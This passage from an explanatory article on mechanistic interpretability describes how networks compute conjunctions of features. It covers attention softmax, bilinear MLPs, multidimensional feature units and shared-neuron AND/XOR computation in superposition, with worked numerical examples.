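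Where the head attends also depends on softmax, which sets each token's weight by its score relative to the others. Suppose each match adds 3 to the score and the text also mentions Mary Poppins and Aunt Sally. "Sue" scores 6, while "Poppins" and "Sally" each score 3. If these are the only three tokens, softmax gives "Sue" 91% of the weight. Without the "Mary" latent at the last token, "Sue" and "Sally" would each score 3 and get 49%. The weights therefore behave more like an AND of the two matches, even though the scores are sums.

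Kamath and colleagues acknowledge this problem and do not yet have an automatic way to find the competing tokens that matter. Many models also make scores depend on the tokens' positions, which the latents don't capture. Still, the terms can predict the effects of interventions. On a similar prompt about "Aunt Sally", they removed the aunt-or-uncle latents from the key side of the relevant heads, and the model predicted generic aunts' names instead of "Sally". They had to do this in 3–10% of all heads, perhaps because later heads compensate for changes to earlier ones.

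### Layers built from products

Attention does not help with the "Michael Jordan" neuron, which combines its inputs within one token's vector in an MLP block. Many current models use gated MLP blocks, in which each neuron computes two weighted sums, applies a nonlinear function to one and multiplies the result by the other. A bilinear layer leaves out the nonlinear function, so each neuron computes (w·x)(v·x). If w·x is a and v·x is b, the neuron's output is ab.

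Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024), in *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability*, show how to read such products from the weights. For any output direction, they combine the neurons' weights into a symmetric matrix Q:

output = xᵀQx

If x is a sum of latent directions, latents i and j contribute 2zᵢzⱼ·dᵢᵀQdⱼ to the output. Apart from the SAE's reconstruction error, this is exact for any values of zᵢ and zⱼ, including combinations nobody has tested.

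The eigenvectors of Q also describe the output exactly, as a weighted sum of squares. For an AND, these are the squares of a + b and a − b, as in the earlier rewriting of ab, so Q has two eigenvalues of equal size and opposite sign. Pearce and colleagues found nearly this pattern in a six-layer model trained on simple children's stories. One output latent is active on words like "not" and "never" and makes positive words such as "good" more likely. It depends on two kinds of input latent being active together, one for negation and one that promotes negative words. The two eigenvalues largest in size are 0.62 and −0.66. The latent's strength, predicted from only their eigenvectors, had a correlation of 0.66 with its actual strength.

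Pearce and colleagues picked this example by hand, but they also tested many other output latents in three models of up to 16 layers. For most of these latents, two eigenvectors gave a correlation above 0.75 on inputs where the latent was active. However, each output latent has its own eigenvectors, so the eigenvectors do not provide one set of features for the whole layer.

The main drawback is that the network must have bilinear layers. *Tensor Methods for Language Models* (2026) notes that deployed models mostly use gated layers with a nonlinear function, which have no exact pairwise form, so a bilinear version requires training from scratch. Pearce and colleagues found that bilinear layers reached the same loss as standard gated ones in the same training time, and a slightly worse loss with the same amount of data. *Preserving Bilinear Weight Spectra with a Signed and Shrunk Quadratic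 Activation Function* (2025) gives a less favorable view of their performance and proposes a different nonlinear function, intended to keep the weights readable.

Pairwise terms also describe only one layer. Two bilinear layers in a row can multiply four inputs together, and the number of factors doubles with each added layer. In *When Are Two Networks the Same?*, Nissen Gonzalez, Albuquerque and colleagues (2026) avoid listing these terms by comparing whole networks through their weights. They also replace softmax attention with a product of two linear attention patterns, so that every part of the network is a polynomial. When they trained a backdoor into an image classifier, their measure detected the change, but comparisons on clean images did not. This is a strong argument for designing networks as polynomials, but it does not help researchers interpret models already in use.

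### Treating several features as one unit

The fourth response is to treat a and b as a single unit, the plane that contains both. Researchers then require factorization only between this unit and others. The neuron's output can be any function of the position in the plane, so the AND does not violate this requirement.

Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) define such units in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*. A feature with several dimensions is reducible if some rotation and shift splits it into two parts that are either statistically independent or never active at the same time. Otherwise it is irreducible. In practice, they measure how close a feature comes to meeting either condition, because real activations seldom meet one exactly.

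Engels and colleagues' main examples are circles. In GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, the days of the week lie in order around a circle, so each day has two coordinates, a sine and a cosine, and both are needed to identify it. Mistral correctly completed 31 of 49 prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". The researchers then replaced one day's position on the circle with another's and set the rest of the activation to its average. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation. They also tried points inside and outside the circle, and the results suggest that Mistral uses the angle to identify the day.

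The experimenters could change the day without changing the number of days to add, which supports separable reading at the level of units. The effects are still not additive, which shows that even well-chosen units can interact. Replacing Monday with Tuesday raises the logit for Thursday if the prompt asks for two days later, but for Friday if it asks for three.

The definition is also purely statistical, as Engels and colleagues acknowledge, and does not use the later computation. If the names Michael and Jordan occurred independently in the data, it would classify them as two features, even though the AND neuron combines them. An alternative is to put two features in the same unit whenever their joint effect differs from the sum of their separate effects. But such units can grow quickly. If one neuron combines a with b, another b with c, and a third c with d, all four features end up in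 one unit with 16 combinations. A unit of ten features has 1,024. If a network has many overlapping interactions, the unit could grow to include the whole activation, and the grouping would then explain nothing.

In *Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds*, Dooms, Gauderis and colleagues (2026) look for units directly. Each of their latents is a weighted sum of squared projections, so it can respond to a region of a plane or larger subspace instead of a single direction. Versions trained with different constraints had different dictionary entries, but each version's entries together covered the same subspaces. This suggests that the units may be more reproducible than the directions within them.

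However, these autoencoders rebuild the products of the activation's coordinates instead of the activation. An activation and its negative have the same products, so in the coloured shapes example the autoencoders cannot distinguish a red square, (1, 1), from a blue circle, (−1, −1). Like ordinary SAEs, they also learn only from reconstruction.

### The same neuron in four descriptions

When a and b are each 0 or 1, all four descriptions give the right output for ReLU(a + b − 1). They differ for SAE latents, which have continuous strengths. For example, if "Michael" is twice as strong as usual and "Jordan" is absent, then a = 2 and b = 0, and the neuron outputs 1 even though only one feature is present.

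| Description | Output for a = 2, b = 0 | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Latent for the pair | 1, if its encoder copies the neuron | An extra latent for each useful pair |
| Product of the two latents | 0 | A coefficient for each pair, or shared directions |
| Bilinear neuron | 0 | A different network |
| Two-dimensional unit | 1 | A description of the output over the whole plane |

The product is also wrong when both features are at half strength, where it gives 0.25 and the ReLU neuron gives 0. A bilinear neuron can be described exactly, but it behaves differently from the ReLU neuron.

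For facts about Michael Jordan, a single latent for the first and last names together seems best, because later layers can use it without the separate names. A product of the two name features, or the neuron's own weights, is more useful for explaining how the network recognises him. A two-dimensional unit makes more sense for the sine and cosine of a weekday, because neither is of much use to the network alone. It is a poor fit for two names that each have many other uses, because it would hide those uses.

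### Many ANDs from shared neurons

So far, the AND has had its own neuron. With 100 features, giving each pair its own neuron would take 4,950 neurons. *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) shows that a layer can share neurons between pairs if only a few features are active at a time.

In this construction, each neuron adds up a random subset of the features, subtracts 1 and applies a ReLU, so it is active when at least two features in its subset are present. To read the AND of a and b, a later layer averages the outputs of all the neurons whose subsets contain both. Suppose there are 100 such neurons, and ten of their subsets also include a third feature. If only a and b are present, all 100 neurons output 1 and the average is 1. If only a and the third feature are present, just those ten neurons output 1, so the average is 0.1 instead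 of 0. If all three are present, the average is 1.1 instead of 1.

For a fixed error and a fixed number of active features, the number of neurons needed grows only as a power of the logarithm of the number of features. If the input features are in superposition, it grows roughly as the square root of the number of features. These results describe very large networks. According to the formula for subset size, a network with 100 features would need about 45,000 neurons before each neuron read only 10% of the features, which is far more than one neuron per pair of features.

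Newgas (2025), in *Compressed Computation*, trained small networks to compute all the pairwise ANDs of 100 inputs, usually with three inputs active and 1,000 neurons. They learned a different solution, in which every neuron reads every input with one of two weights. Typical values are +0.1 for about three-quarters of the inputs and −0.25 for the rest. For any pair, this gives four groups of neurons. With a constant of 0.05 added to each neuron's input and no other features present, their outputs are:

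| Weights on a and b | Neither present | Only a | Only b | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +0.1, +0.1 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.25 |
| +0.1, −0.25 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 |
| −0.25, +0.1 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.15 | 0 |
| −0.25, −0.25 | 0.05 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Adding the first and last rows, subtracting the middle two and multiplying by 4 gives 0, 0, 0 and 1, which is the AND. Other active features add noise, but averaging over many neurons in each group reduces it.

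The networks used this solution even when they had 4,950 neurons, enough to give each pair its own. Such a network would have no "Michael Jordan" neuron, because every neuron contributes to every AND. The conjunction could still have a direction in the space of neurons, so a latent could represent it.

With ten or more active inputs, some networks output 0.4(a + b) instead of the AND. This is the best multiple of a + b because Newgas gave equal weight in training to pairs with neither, one or both inputs present. A network can therefore replace a conjunction with an additive approximation when interference is too strong. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) cautions that what small models learn depends on their architecture and loss, so language models may use other solutions.

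When conjunctions share neurons, their errors can also occur together. Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *The Ball and the Box*, analyse a single layer that computes logical functions of randomly encoded features. They find that rare cases can produce many errors at once, because different outputs depend on the same readings of the activation. Someone who tests conjunctions one at a time could miss that their errors can occur together.

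### ANDs and XORs that nothing reads

The four groups of neurons in Newgas's networks can also give the XOR of a and b. Adding the two middle rows of the table, subtracting twice the last row and multiplying by 6⅔ gives 0, 1, 1 and 0. With suitable weights, the groups can give any function of the two inputs, although the networks were trained only to compute the ANDs. The XOR can be read whenever a, b and their AND can all be read, because it equals a + b − 2·AND.

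This may help to explain a puzzling result from language models. An experimenter gave Llama 2 13B statements about cities. Each statement began with "Alice:" or "Bob:", and some contained "not". A linear classifier trained on a middle layer's activations could tell almost perfectly whether exactly one of "Alice" and "not" was present, which is the XOR of the two features. The model has no obvious use for this fact. If it had learned specifically to compute the XOR of every pair of features, it would have to represent an enormous number of useless combinations.

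Hänni and colleagues prove that a wide enough layer with random weights makes every pairwise AND readable when few features are active. The method resembles the one for Newgas's networks. For each pair, it adds the activations of the neurons whose weights on the two features have the same sign and subtracts the others. The network doesn't have to learn the ANDs or use them later, so a classifier could find many ANDs and XORs that play no part in the computation.

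Random weights do not seem to be the whole explanation for Llama, though. When the experimenter shuffled the model's weights, the classifier could no longer beat 75% accuracy, which it could get by detecting whether either word was present. The trained model may compute many useful features that are slightly correlated with the XOR, which the classifier combines. The classifier could then read the XOR even if the model did not use it as a variable.

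Even if a classifier can detect a conjunction of two features perfectly, the dictionary needs a latent for it only if changing the conjunction's direction, while holding the two separate features fixed, affects the later computation.
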